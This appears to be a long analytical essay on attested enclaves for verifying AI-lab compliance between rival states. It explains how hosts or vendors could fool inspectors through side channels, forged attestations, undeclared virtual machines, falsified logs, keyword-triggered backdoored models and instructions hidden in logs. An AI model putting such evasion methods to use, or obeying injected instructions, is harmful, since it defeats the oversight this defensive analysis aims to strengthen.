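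A model that runs on a CPU can leak the text it processes. Some software saves time by skipping the parts of a model that a given word does not activate, so the pattern of memory accesses depends on the text. In *SparSEEty*, Jo, Park and colleagues (2026) monitored 100 of a model's neurons inside a TDX machine and recovered both prompts and replies almost word for word. The attack slowed the model by only 3.7% to 7.2%. The host needs a copy of the model's basic weights, which it would have if the parties had agreed on an open-weight model. The parties could avoid this attack by using software that doesn't skip parts of the model, or by running the model on a protected GPU, whose memory accesses the host cannot see.

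| Part of the inspector | What the host might learn | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Code that opens and sorts the logs | Which kinds of record they contain, and sometimes the contents | Reading every record in the same order, whatever it says |
| Tokenizer | Most of the text | Oblivious RAM, and padding to hide the length |
| Language model on a CPU | Most of the text, if the software skips inactive parts | Turning the shortcut off |
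| Code that signs the answer | The signing key | Encryption software that resists side channels, and a new key for each run |
| Total running time | Whether and where the inspector found a violation | Releasing every answer at a fixed time, and never stopping early |

A program that only adds up computation is much easier to protect than one that reads text, because developers can make it perform the same steps on any log of a given size. This is another reason to use ordinary code for exact rules.

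The inspector could also watch for surveillance by the host. Hornetz and colleagues note that their attack causes unusually many page faults, which are interruptions that occur when a program tries to access memory the host has blocked. They add that a monitor inside the virtual machine could count these faults. The inspector could then stop before reading much. This might deter a host that feared getting caught, although Jo and colleagues designed their attack to cause few interruptions.

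An inspected laboratory that hosts the machine could use the same leaks to read its rival's secret tests as they passed through the tokenizer.

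## Who can vouch for a chip, and can they be compelled?

Even if no host could break an enclave, the chip's manufacturer could still forge the enclave's reports, because verifiers rely on the manufacturer to say which keys belong to real chips. Gloria Z considers this the hardest part of the technology to accept.

### What each vendor controls

According to Sakurai, enclave vendors know either the attestation key or the secret behind it. AMD's certificate service is consistent with this. After each firmware update, AMD can supply a certificate for the chip's new key to anyone who sends the chip's identifier and version numbers. It can presumably do this only because it has kept the chip's secret or something derived from it. There is less doubt about the keys AMD offers to cloud companies, because Asad and colleagues report that AMD keeps the seeds.

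Intel distinguishes two kinds of secret, one of which protects data that an enclave stores on disk. Intel says it generates this secret at random, burns it into the chip and then removes all traces of it from its own systems. It said this in reply to a customer who could not validate the claim, and it gave the customer no way to do so.

Intel can know more about the attestation keys. In a server with several processors, the processors agree on shared keys when the machine is assembled, and the machine sends these keys, encrypted, to Intel. Intel stores them if the owner registers the machine directly. If the owner uses another route, Intel says it discards them as soon as it has derived the key it needs to certify. A flag in the certificate shows whether Intel stored the keys, so a cautious verifier could insist on a machine whose keys Intel says it has discarded. Even the stored keys are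 not enough to decrypt an enclave's saved data, according to Intel's guide to these servers.

NVIDIA burns an identity key into each GPU. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs how the system works and traces a chain of five certificates from the GPU's attestation key to NVIDIA's root. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* describes three services that the company runs to support attestation. One publishes signed reference values for genuine firmware and drivers, one reports revoked certificates, and one carries out the whole verification. Customers can run the verification on their own computers, but they still need NVIDIA's reference values and revocation reports.

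Choosing another company's verifier does not avoid this. Intel's verification service checks the processor's evidence itself but sends the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA.

| Vendor's power | What a dishonest vendor could do | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Certifying keys | Certify a key made on an ordinary computer | A verifier that recorded the real chip's public key beforehand |
| Knowing a chip's secret | Sign a false report with the real chip's key | Nobody, from the report alone |
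| Signing firmware | Sign a version with a back door for one machine | Someone who copies the firmware off that machine and compares it with the public release |
| Publishing reference values | Approve altered GPU firmware | A verifier that keeps its own list of approved values |
| Running a verification service | Approve a report that should fail | A verifier that also checks the evidence itself |
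| Revoking certificates | Disable a rival's machines, or leave a stolen key valid | Everyone, if machines stop passing; probably nobody, if a stolen key stays valid |

### Firmware for one machine

Trask and colleagues accept that customers have to trust the vendor's closed firmware, but argue that the risk is limited because every user gets the same firmware, so an operator cannot use it to target one victim. This is true of an operator acting alone, but the vendor could sign a special version and give it to one host.

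An AMD report might not reveal the substitution. It identifies the secure processor's firmware by version number, and *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* notes that AMD can issue several releases under the same security version. A back-doored release could therefore carry the same number as one without a back door. As a remedy, the paper discusses deriving the chip's key from the firmware's contents as well as its version, so that altered firmware would produce a different key. AMD would lose some flexibility in managing updates, and a verifier would still have to know which key to expect.

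NVIDIA's GPUs already work roughly this way. Gu and colleagues found that the GPU mixes measurements of its firmware into its attestation key, and that its report contains up to 64 measurements for the verifier to compare with reference values. Two states could save the reference values for a release they had both examined and refuse any others, even ones NVIDIA had signed.

They would still know little about what the approved firmware does. Gu and colleagues scanned the H100's control registers from the host with confidential mode on, and 1,042 still returned values. Most of these have no public documentation. They may well be harmless, but only NVIDIA can say what they are for. AMD published part of its secure processor's source code in 2023, and an outside researcher soon found several flaws in it, which suggests that publication helps.

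### When host and vendor would have to collude

Defenders of enclaves often argue that the vendor's power matters little because the vendor does not have the machine. Hosts have broken enclaves with interposers and firmware flaws without a vendor's help, so Trask and colleagues' claim that the cloud company and the chipmaker "would have to collude" to break the guarantees is wrong as a general statement. It is more accurate for attacks that rely on the vendor's own powers.

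A forged report is useful only to someone who can answer the verifier in the enclave's place. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a manufacturer working with a spy agency could add a fake enclave to a network, perhaps without detection, but this would not necessarily let it decrypt an enclave that was already running. In an inspection, the host would have to divert the verifier to the fake enclave before the inspected laboratory released the key to its logs. Installing special firmware would also require the host.

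The argument is convincing for a German manufacturer that rents an AMD server from an American cloud company and worries about the cloud company's staff. AMD would risk its whole server business to help those staff, for almost no gain. If the manufacturer worries about American intelligence agencies, the argument is much weaker, because the cloud company and AMD are subject to the same government. Collusion would then take two orders from that government. Each extra company still adds people who might object or leak, but it no longer adds a party with opposing interests.

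Between rival states, the result depends on who hosts the machine and who can give orders to the vendor. Suppose the United States is inspecting a Chinese laboratory.

| Host | Chip vendor | Could China forge "compliant"? | Could the United States steal the logs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | American | Only by breaking the chip without the vendor's help | Only with a way to get data out of a Chinese building |
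| China | Chinese | Yes, by ordering the vendor to help | Only by attacking the building or the chip |
| United States | American | Only by attacking the building or the chip | Yes, by ordering the vendor to help |
| United States | Chinese | Only through a back door built in beforehand | Only by breaking the chip without the vendor's help |

An enclave therefore gives the most protection when the host and the vendor are on opposite sides. An American chip in a Chinese building would suit this inspection fairly well, provided that guards or seals keep the host away from the memory modules. The United States can trust the vendor not to help China, and China controls every cable that leaves the building. The United States might still use the vendor to fabricate a violation, so China would want the right to repeat a disputed inspection on another chip.

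The same chip is a poor choice when China inspects an American laboratory in the United States, because the American government could give orders to the host, the vendor and the inspected party. Google's three roles in the Gemini pilot raised a smaller version of this problem. A reciprocal agreement would therefore need vendors from at least two countries.

### What governments have ordered companies to do

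No government is publicly known to have made Intel, AMD or NVIDIA certify a false key. Gloria Z says only that secret cooperation "may not be so far-fetched" when national security is at stake, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* says the technical design cannot rule it out. Both are reasonable conjectures, and governments have made comparable demands of other technology companies.

The closest case is from 2016, when an American court ordered Apple to write software that would remove the passcode limits on an iPhone used by an attacker in San Bernardino, California. Apple would have had to sign the software, which was to work only on that phone, much like firmware with a back door for a single server. The court relied on the All Writs Act, a general power that dates from 1789. Apple contested the order, and the government dropped the case after finding another way into the phone, so the courts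 never settled whether the government could compel a company to sign software.

Another American court had gone further in 2013, ordering the encrypted email company Lavabit to hand over the private keys that protected all its customers' connections. The court forbade Lavabit's owner to discuss the order, and he eventually surrendered the keys and closed the company. The case shows that a court can demand a key that protects everyone in order to reach one person, although a chipmaker's root key would be a far more valuable target and a chipmaker would have better lawyers.

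Other countries have broader powers on paper. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support intelligence work and keep it secret. Britain's Investigatory Powers Act of 2016 lets ministers order communications companies to maintain the ability to give access to data, and forbids them to reveal the order. In early 2025 newspapers reported that Apple had received such an order about encrypted backups, and Apple then withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British users. It is less clear whether the Act could apply to a company that only makes or designs chips.

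A government may not need a legal order if it can steal a manufacturer's keys. In 2015 The Intercept reported, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that American and British agencies had broken into Gemalto, a maker of SIM cards, to steal the keys it put on the cards. Gemalto said that an attack had probably happened but denied a massive theft of keys. Like an enclave chip, a SIM card relies for its security on a secret installed by the manufacturer. *Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP Software Interface* (2024) models an attacker who can obtain AMD's root key and intermediate signing key.

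A government can also own the vendor. In 2020, The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed that the CIA and West German intelligence had for decades secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and weakened the machines it sold to other governments. Customers had chosen the company partly because Switzerland was neutral, so two rival states should be careful about trusting a vendor just because it comes from a third country.

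### Cutting off a rival

Governments routinely order companies to withhold technology, and they usually announce these orders. In 2022 the United States began requiring a licence to export NVIDIA's A100 and H100 GPUs to China. It could presumably restrict certificates and verification services too. NVIDIA announced that from August 2025 customers would need an account to use its attestation services, which would make it easier to exclude a particular customer.

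An inspected state could welcome such a cut-off, because it would give the state an innocent excuse for a missed inspection. The two sides can reduce this risk by keeping their own copies of the certificates and reference values. Intel supplies software for storing certificates locally. Using local copies also keeps the vendor from learning when and where an inspection is happening. A verifier that requests a certificate from AMD has to send the chip's identifier, so AMD, and any government that could demand its records, might learn which machine the verifier was checking.

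But local copies of AMD's certificates go out of date with each firmware update. A verifier that stopped checking for revocations would also miss a genuine warning that somebody had stolen a key. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* shows that the company can place a certificate on hold, a form of revocation that adds a warning to the verification result. The two states would need to agree in advance how to respond to such a warning. They might stop using the GPU but count the missed inspection against neither side until both had seen the reason for the hold.

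### Chips from outside the United States

The main alternative design comes from Arm, a British company that licenses processor designs to other firms. Its Confidential Compute Architecture protects whole virtual machines, as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP do. In September 2026, Sakurai had to test it in an emulator because no production hardware was available. Arm's licensing model would spread the power to certify keys among many chipmakers, including some outside the United States, but each chipmaker would still have to vouch for its own chips.

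Chinese companies already make server processors with attestation. Hygon began with a licence for AMD's first-generation Zen design, and its enclave technology, China Secure Virtualization, descends from AMD's SEV. Hygon's certificates lead to its own root key, so a verifier would follow much the same steps as for an AMD chip but would have to trust Hygon instead of AMD. The chips also support Chinese encryption standards. Huawei's Arm-based Kunpeng server processors have enclaves too.

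The United States would probably see a Hygon attestation much as China sees one from AMD. Washington placed Hygon on a trade blacklist in 2019, citing ties to the Chinese military. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned NVIDIA over alleged back doors in its H20 chips, and NVIDIA denied there were any. Neither action shows that the chips were rigged, but officials who have accused a company would find it hard to rely on its attestations in a treaty.

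Each side might still find the other's chips useful. An American inspector could run on a Hygon chip in the United States to reassure China that its logs were safe, and an AMD chip in China could reassure the United States about the answer. Each side would be trusting its own vendor to guard a machine in the other's territory. However, each host would have to let a rival's chip process sensitive data in its buildings, and would want to isolate that chip from every network.

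### One inspector on three vendors' enclaves

The two states might instead run the same inspector on three vendors' enclaves and accept an answer only if all three agree. Suppose an attacker tries to break all three, with a 10% chance of success against each, independently of the others. Its chance of forging an answer is then 0.1%, because it has to break every enclave, but its chance of stealing the logs is about 27%, because each machine has a full copy and breaking any one is enough.

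chance of a forged answer = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

chance of a leak = 1 − (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.271

| Number of enclaves that must agree | Chance of a forged answer | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 19% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 41.0% |

Moving from one enclave to three makes a forgery a hundred times less likely but nearly triples the chance of a leak. The arrangement therefore suits the inspecting party much better than the inspected party. It also makes sabotage easier, because the attacker has a 27% chance of being able to break one or two of the machines but not all three, and could then make them disagree and block the answer. If the states accepted any answer that two of the three machines agreed on, one broken machine could not block the answer, but the chance of a forgery would rise to 2.8% and the chance of a leak would stay the same.

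These figures depend heavily on the enclaves failing independently, and enclaves on today's chips would not. Intel's and AMD's chips share the weakness that interposers exploit, and the US government has authority over both companies. NVIDIA would not be an independent third vendor, because its H100 enclaves rely on an Intel or AMD enclave. Its Rubin systems do not have to, but the US government has authority over NVIDIA too. If all three machines used NVIDIA GPUs to run a language model, a back door in the GPUs would defeat all three at once.

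Hygon would add a vendor under another government's authority, but its technology and AMD's have a common origin. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* notes that researchers have made AMD's first-generation Zen processors run firmware that AMD had not signed. Hygon may have fixed such flaws, but outsiders have published much less about its chips than about AMD's.

A simple model shows how much a shared weakness matters. Let *c* be the chance that the attacker has one method that breaks all three enclaves. Otherwise, each enclave fails independently with probability *q*, chosen so that any single enclave still has a 10% chance of failing overall:

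c + (1 − c)q = 0.1

chance of a forged answer = c + (1 − c)q³

chance of a leak = 1 − (1 − c)(1 − q)³

| Chance of a shared break | Chance of a forged answer | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 25.6% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 19.2% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |

Even a 1% chance of a shared break makes a forgery about eleven times as likely. The leak becomes less likely only because the failures now tend to happen together. In the last row, the three enclaves always fail together and give no more protection than one. All three also run the same inspector, so an instruction hidden in the logs could make it give the same false answer on every machine.

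The 10% figure is also wrong for a vendor that the attacker can compel. Suppose the three chips came from an American vendor, a Chinese vendor and a third vendor that neither state controlled. If the United States could fully compel its own vendor and had a 10% chance of breaking each of the other two chips, it would have a 1% chance of forging an answer. It would be certain to break at least one enclave, and could read the logs if it could also get them out of the building. China would be in the same position with its own vendor.

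Using several vendors therefore protects the answer well, but the two sides need something other than the enclaves to protect the data. They could isolate all three machines in a guarded room, as Cankaya proposes for machines without enclaves. If the inspector only added up the computation in a training log, the two sides could also use multi-party computation, so that a thief would have to break all three machines to read the data. A suitable protocol would detect a false result as long as one machine was sound.

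## Does attestation show that the right inspector saw the right data?

Even if the enclave is unbroken and the vendor is honest, the inspecting party can receive a wrong answer. The measurement may leave out something that changes how the inspector behaves, or the logs may be false or incomplete before they reach the enclave.

The best public evidence about measurements comes from WhatsApp. Its owner, Meta, offers a feature in which a language model summarizes unread messages inside an enclave that Meta should not be able to read. The enclave combines AMD's SEV-SNP with NVIDIA GPUs. The user's phone checks the attestation and does not send the messages if the check fails. Meta is the host, so the phone is in much the same position as an inspecting party that distrusts the machine's owner.

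### What WhatsApp's measurement missed

Before the launch, Meta hired the security company Trail of Bits to review the service on the assumption that Meta's own staff might attack it. Six consultants with full access to the source code spent 12 engineer-weeks on the review in February 2025. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), the complete audit, lists 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. Trail of Bits later explained four of the eight in its public article about the audit.

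One weakness was that the host gave the virtual machine a disk of unmeasured files at startup. One file contained environment variables, named settings that programs read as they start. A dishonest employee could have used such a setting to load extra code with full privileges, and the attestation would still have passed because the measured software had not changed. Meta now accepts only a fixed list of settings, with short values made up of harmless characters.

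The measurement also left out the ACPI tables, which describe the hardware to the operating system and can contain small programs. A hostile hypervisor could have described a nonexistent device and used it to read and change the virtual machine's memory during start-up. Meta has since added the expected hash of the tables to the measurement, and new start-up software checks the tables against that hash.

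The phone also checked firmware versions incorrectly. The version appears both in the attestation report, where the firmware writes it, and in the certificate that AMD issues for the signing key. WhatsApp relied on the version in the report, so an attacker who had taken over old firmware could make it report a newer version. The phone now also checks the version in AMD's certificate, which the firmware cannot alter.

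Finally, the reports contained no nonce, so an employee could have broken into the enclave once, on a privately bought AMD server, and replayed its report with the stolen key from then on. Hess and colleagues note that some side-channel attacks need millions of signatures, which are much easier to collect in private than from a live service. Each report now includes a random number from the phone's connection.

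The other four serious issues were similar. Phones accepted reports from any genuine AMD chip, including chips whose keys researchers had already extracted and put online. They also accepted measurements from test logs that nobody monitored. The virtual machines that ran the language model did not check the GPU's attestation, and outsiders could not rebuild the software. Meta fully resolved six of the eight serious issues, but only partly resolved phones' acceptance of any genuine AMD chip and outsiders' inability to rebuild the software. Of all 28 issues, it resolved 16, partly resolved four and left eight minor ones open.

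Meta's white paper, *Private Processing for WhatsApp*, states that unauthorised people cannot add, remove or alter code running in the enclave. The version that Trail of Bits first audited did not meet this claim. Meta deserves credit for publishing the audit. Other companies may have the same problems without knowing it, and Trail of Bits expects other enclave services to repeat these mistakes.

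Two laboratories could avoid some of these problems by agreeing on one program, one measurement and one chip, whereas WhatsApp serves many phones from many machines and updates its software often. But some inputs, including the Plan and the logs in Rinberg's prototype, have to arrive after the measurement. The inspector should treat all of these inputs as hostile.

The laboratories should also test what happens when a check fails. One WhatsApp program compared the model's files with published hashes. When Hess and colleagues altered a file, the program reported an error, but the main service started anyway.

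### How much one audit can miss

Meta also hired NCC Group, another security company, to review the service. *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025) reports that the review took 115 person-days and produced 21 findings, none rated higher than medium. Both teams noticed the unmeasured configuration file and the unchecked firmware version, but Trail of Bits rated both flaws high and NCC Group rated them low. NCC Group described the configuration file as a way to change network addresses and port numbers undetected, and did not mention that the file could load code.

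Each team also found problems that the other did not list. NCC Group noticed that the host could attach an extra network card to the virtual machine and perhaps send private data out through it. In an inspection, this would give hostile code a way around the output filter. NCC Group's list does not include the hardware tables.

By a rough matching, about seven problems appear on both lists. Biologists estimate animal populations from the overlap between two counts, and the same method gives

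estimated total = 28 × 21 ÷ 7 = 84 problems

The two teams together found about 42 problems. The estimate is probably too high, because the teams had different assignments and Meta was repairing the service while they worked. Most of the problems were minor. Still, the teams' findings overlapped so little that they probably missed some problems, and two laboratories should probably pay for more than one audit.

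Bakos Lang and colleagues also point out that the host controls the enclave's clock. By setting the clock back, a host could make one enclave accept an expired approval for another enclave's old, flawed software. WhatsApp's enclaves now use the later of their own clock's time and the time the phone sends. An inspector could take the date from the verifier in the same way.

NCC Group has also reviewed Private AI Compute, Google's service for processing phone users' data with larger models in the cloud. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) reports fewer findings, but the review was narrower.

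| | Hess and colleagues on WhatsApp | Bakos Lang and colleagues on WhatsApp | Anderson and colleagues on Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | 12 engineer-weeks | 115 person-days | 100 person-days, 15 of them on the public summary |
| Findings | 28 | 21 | 11 |
| Most serious | 8 high | 3 medium | 3 medium |
| AMD-based enclave platform | Covered, except AMD's own firmware | Covered, except AMD's own services and procedures | Excluded |
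| Repairs | 16 complete, 4 partial, 8 left open | 16 complete, 5 left open | In progress in November 2025 |

The lower count does not show that Google's service is safer. The review excluded the AMD-based platform that Google's enclaves run on, which is roughly equivalent to the part of WhatsApp's system where the unmeasured configuration and hardware tables were found. The reviewers also could not tell whether Google's transparency log, its record of approved software, covered every configuration file that affects security.

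Google's design would also be hard to use between rivals. A central Google system, rather than the phone, checks the enclave's attestation and then allows the phone's data to be decrypted for the enclave. Anderson and colleagues conclude that this protects users well against a rogue administrator, but that Google "as a whole organization" could still expose their data. At the time, only Google and auditors it admitted could verify the software, although Google planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence.

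### A hash of software that nobody has read

A measurement identifies a program but does not show what it does. People can read source code, but the chip measures the compiled program. Hess and colleagues note that changing a single instruction could add a back door.

Their example is WhatsApp's bootloader, the program that checks the operating system's files before starting it. Meta's engineers compiled it by hand, so one of them could have substituted a version that compared only 4 bytes of each 32-byte hash. An ordinary computer can find a malicious file that matches 4 bytes in about 4 billion attempts, while matching all 32 is impossible in practice. The altered bootloader would have behaved normally in ordinary tests, and Meta would have published its measurement as genuine.

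A reproducible build would have exposed the substitution. Gloria Z says that full reproducibility is still unusual, because builds often pick up details of the machine that made them. A common alternative is a trusted build service, such as GitHub Actions, which signs a statement that a program came from particular source code. This is probably good enough for most customers, but two rival states would both have to trust GitHub, which belongs to Microsoft.

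Even a well-funded company can struggle to let outsiders verify its system. In *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025), Meta promised that independent researchers would be able to "continuously verify" the system. Meta has since automated its builds and recorded where their components come from, but when the audit ended, outsiders still could not reproduce the virtual machine's software. Google had a similar difficulty with the operating system in the Gemini pilot. Meta planned to let anyone download WhatsApp's virtual machine images, but to show the model and its prompts only to reviewers who signed a confidentiality agreement. Bakos Lang and colleagues suggest leaving copies of such private files with a third party, who could later prove what the enclave had run.

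Reproducible builds do not help if the hash leaves out something important. For its private files, Meta hashed the contents of each file and then hashed the results together, without the file names:

published hash = SHA-256(SHA-256(contents of file 1), SHA-256(contents of file 2))

An employee could rename files while keeping them in the same order, which would leave the hash unchanged but make the enclave use a file that reviewers had thought it would ignore. Meta has left this issue open, arguing that the private files cannot contain executable code and that its internal controls make the attack difficult.

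Anderson and colleagues found a related weakness in Google's log, which joined several text values with spaces before hashing them. The values "alice bob" and "charlie" would therefore give the same hash as "alice" and "bob charlie". The researchers thought the effect on Google's service was minimal.

An ambiguous hash could matter much more in an inspection, where a laboratory might exploit it to relabel the log of a large training run as the log of a small test, or to swap the agreed rules for a draft that the rival had rejected. The two sides can prevent this fairly easily by hashing the name, length and position of every file along with its contents. Gloria Z warns that the same kind of ambiguity could give two very different AI models the same hash.

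Reading the source code also does little to explain a language model, because the model's weights are billions of numbers. Hess and colleagues describe how Meta's engineers could train a model to reply differently when it sees certain keywords. A hash would confirm that the enclave had loaded that model but would not reveal that it had been trained this way. Two laboratories could reduce the risk by choosing a model that neither of them had trained.

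### A valid proof of a wrong verdict

In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) clearly demonstrate what attestation leaves unproved. A guardrail is a program that checks an AI agent's actions or replies for harm or error. They ran a public guardrail and a private agent together in an enclave on Amazon's cloud. Users could then verify, without learning how the agent worked, that the guardrail had checked a reply.

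In the tests, attestation checks caught all ten changes to the guardrail's code and all 200 attempts to alter a report or a reply. The guardrail itself was much less reliable. Llama Guard 3, an open safety classifier, recognised only 54% of the unsafe examples in a standard dataset, and 41% of the examples it flagged as unsafe were safe. Users would have received an equally valid attestation whether its verdict was right or wrong. Newer classifiers may well do better, but their attestations wouldn't show when they were wrong either.

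Llama Guard also ran outside the enclave. The attested program sent each message to an online service and used the verdict it received. The attestation therefore covered the program but not the service, which users had to trust. Rowstron's experiment, which sent files to Gemini, had the same limitation. An inspection should either keep the model inside the enclave or also attest the machine that runs it.

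A dishonest developer could also get around a genuine guardrail by practising on a copy of its public code, as a customer could with the open-weight model in Rinberg's prototype. The private agent, which the enclave does not measure, might run commands that bypass the guardrail. Jin, Duan and colleagues suggest restricting the agent to text instructions that cannot execute. An inspector should likewise read the logs only as data and never run anything in them.

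### Fixing the logs before anyone asks for them

Even if both laboratories have read the inspector's code, built it themselves and found it accurate, the code can check only the logs it receives. The inspected laboratory might leave out its largest training run, reduce the recorded computation, or supply logs from a different project.

To rule out later editing, the laboratory can publish a commitment whenever it creates a record:

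commitment = Hash(record, random number)

The random number stops the rival from guessing what the record contains. Without it, the rival could hash every likely amount of computation until one matched. During the inspection, the laboratory gives the inspector the record and the random number, and the inspector recomputes the hash.

A laboratory with millions of records can combine their hashes in a Merkle tree. It hashes them in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash remains, called the root. By publishing one root an hour, the laboratory commits to every record from that hour. It can later prove that a record was included by supplying one neighbouring hash from each level of the tree, or about 20 hashes for a million records.

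Gloria Z describes how an auditor could use these commitments for random checks like Cankaya's, with an enclave repeating the calculations. For each piece of work, the company declares the model, input, output and time in hashed form. It must then prove that the declarations the auditor picks were part of its earlier commitments.

A laboratory that commits to its logs every hour has to invent any false record before it knows which records the auditor will choose. If it commits only when the inspection begins, it has time to prepare a consistent set of false logs. Even hourly commitments do not reveal work the laboratory never recorded, though network taps could provide hashes of traffic it chose not to declare.

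### Taking data directly from its source

Sometimes another organisation has a copy of the relevant data. If the inspected laboratory rents its GPUs, the cloud company has billing records that show how many the laboratory used and for how long. The inspector could connect to the cloud company and collect these records itself.

Jin, Duan and colleagues explain how an enclave can safely call an outside service. The measured program encrypts the connection and accepts only a certificate that its developers specified in advance, a method called certificate pinning. The host still carries the traffic but cannot read it or pretend to be the service. The rival can read the inspector's code to see which source it will contact.

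This method is useful only if whoever runs the source is honest. If the inspected laboratory runs the server that supplies the logs, a direct connection shows only that the logs came from the laboratory. The host can also block the connection, in which case the inspector should report a failure and refuse any copy of the data that the host offers instead.

A laboratory that owns its data centre may have few independent sources of data, perhaps only the electricity company's meter readings. It could instead run its training software in an enclave that writes the logs. Gloria Z suggests that attested software could record the computing resources each job uses and regularly add a summary to a log that reveals any tampering. The laboratory could not then edit a summary before the inspector saw it. But the log would cover only jobs that used the attested software, and the laboratory could run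 other jobs without it.

### An undeclared virtual machine

A host can start a second virtual machine beside the attested one, and it would not appear in any of these logs. The second machine could train a model while all the declared machines passed attestation.

Gloria Z works out how much this could matter for a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the host diverts 1% of them, it has 100 GPUs for undeclared work:

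100 × 10¹⁵ = 10¹⁷ operations a second

10²⁴ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days

The total of 10²⁴ operations is the "strict threshold" in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The calculation assumes the GPUs always run at full speed. Real training runs often achieve less than half of that, so the last column below assumes 40%.

| Share of GPUs diverted | Number of GPUs | Time to 10²⁴ operations at full use | Time at 40% use |
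|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 3.2 years | 7.9 years |
| 1% | 100 | 116 days | 289 days |
| 5% | 500 | 23 days | 58 days |
| 10% | 1,000 | 12 days | 29 days |

If this data centre ran at full use for a year, an inspector would have to account for all but about 0.3% of its capacity to rule out 10²⁴ undeclared operations. In a fleet of 200,000 similar GPUs, like the one in Cankaya's example, the inspector would have to account for all but 0.016%.

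The two laboratories could begin by listing every GPU and requiring each one to attest. The host would then have to make the diverted GPUs look busy with permitted work. If it invented whole jobs, random checks like Cankaya's would work fairly well. The host might do better to overstate every job by 1%. An inspector would notice this only by measuring computing time more precisely than it normally varies.

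Surprise tests of a GPU's memory could help. If a GPU is supposed to hold a particular model, the inspector can ask for a quick calculation that uses the model's weights. A GPU that had to load the weights first would answer too late. Gloria Z also suggests monitoring electricity use and network traffic, because training produces different patterns from answering users' requests. The host would have to keep its false account consistent with all these measurements.

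Normal variation in a data centre's electricity use might still hide a 1% diversion. Finer measurements could leak the laboratory's secrets, and Gloria Z is unsure how detailed they can be without doing so. Until the two laboratories can account for nearly all the GPUs, the inspector should answer a narrower question, such as whether every declared training run stayed below the limit.

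## How much do the answers themselves reveal?

Even a correct answer to a narrow question gives the inspecting party information. Over many inspections, that party may learn things the inspected party never agreed to release. The output filter limits how much each answer can reveal.

Information is measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A run that can end in *k* distinguishable ways reveals at most

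log₂ k bits

The strictest filter proposed for the monitoring prototype has two results, so an answer can reveal at most one bit. But an inspector that can answer only "compliant" or "not compliant" usually has a third outcome, because the inspecting party will notice if the machine crashes and no answer arrives. That raises the limit to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Rowstron's inspector can answer true, false, unsure or error, so its limit is two bits.

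### How many runs it takes to steal a key

Suppose the logs contain a 128-bit encryption key, a string of 128 zeros and ones, and the inspecting party can ask any yes-or-no question. It could ask whether each digit is 1, one digit per run, and have the whole key after 128 runs. No other choice of questions is guaranteed to take fewer runs, because 127 answers can distinguish only half of the possible keys.

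If the inspecting party can also make the program fail on purpose, each run can reveal one of three outcomes. It then needs at least 81 runs, because

3⁸⁰ < 2¹²⁸ < 3⁸¹

| What the inspecting party can observe | Possible outcomes | Limit per run | Runs needed for the key | Time at one run a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two results | 2 | 1 bit | 128 | 2.5 years |
| Two results or a failure | 3 | 1.58 bits | 81 | 1.6 years |
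| True, false, unsure or error | 4 | 2 bits | 64 | 1.2 years |
| Two results, each at one of eight possible times | 16 | 4 bits | 32 | 7 months |

Stealing the key would take almost eleven years at one yes-or-no answer a month, but less than six days at one an hour. The number of runs therefore matters as much as the size of each answer. A key is close to the worst case, since it is short and very valuable.

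Who chooses the questions matters just as much. If the two laboratories have fixed both the question and the data, 128 runs of a reliable inspector give the same answer 128 times and reveal only one bit in total. But if the rival can choose the threshold in the question "Did the largest training run use more than this many operations?", it can learn much more. Knowing that the true figure is between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶, it could halve the range on a logarithmic scale with each question and find the figure to within half a percent after ten answers. Each question would look like a reasonable compliance check.

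If the rival can change the dates between questions, it can ask about January to March, then January to April, and compare the answers to learn something about April alone. The scope that both sides sign under the protocol in *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* should therefore include dates, thresholds and the choice of files.

The inspected laboratory could also misuse repeated runs by submitting one altered log after another and using the verdicts to gradually work out what the rival's secret tests check for. Requiring it to commit to a single version of the logs in advance largely prevents this.

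Someone also has to count the runs, and a host might try to reset the count by restarting the machine. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google deals with this in a system that analyses data from people's phones. A group of enclaves keeps the decryption keys in the same memory as the record of how often each piece of data has been used. An operator who wipes the record also destroys the keys, and nobody can read the data again.

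### Clocks, crashes and signatures

A program can also leak information through the time it finishes and the amount it writes. *Ryoan* (Hunt, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) describes a system for users who distrust both the program and the machine's owner, and suspect the two are colluding. The system confines the program inside an Intel SGX enclave and stops it from calling the operating system once it has received the secret data. It also pads or cuts the program's output to a length that depends only on the length of the input.

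Running time is harder to control. Hunt and colleagues point out that a program able to finish at any of eight set times can reveal three bits by when it finishes. Making every run last as long as the slowest would remove this leak but delay the faster runs. They left this for future work. Releasing every answer at a fixed time would hide the running time from a remote inspecting party, but not from a host that can watch the processor.

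Ryoan also lets a program process each input only once and then clears its memory. Otherwise a malicious program with access to random numbers could leak a different part of the data each time someone submitted it. Language models often use random numbers to choose their words, so an inspector should either turn off this random choice or generate the random numbers from a seed that both sides fixed beforehand.

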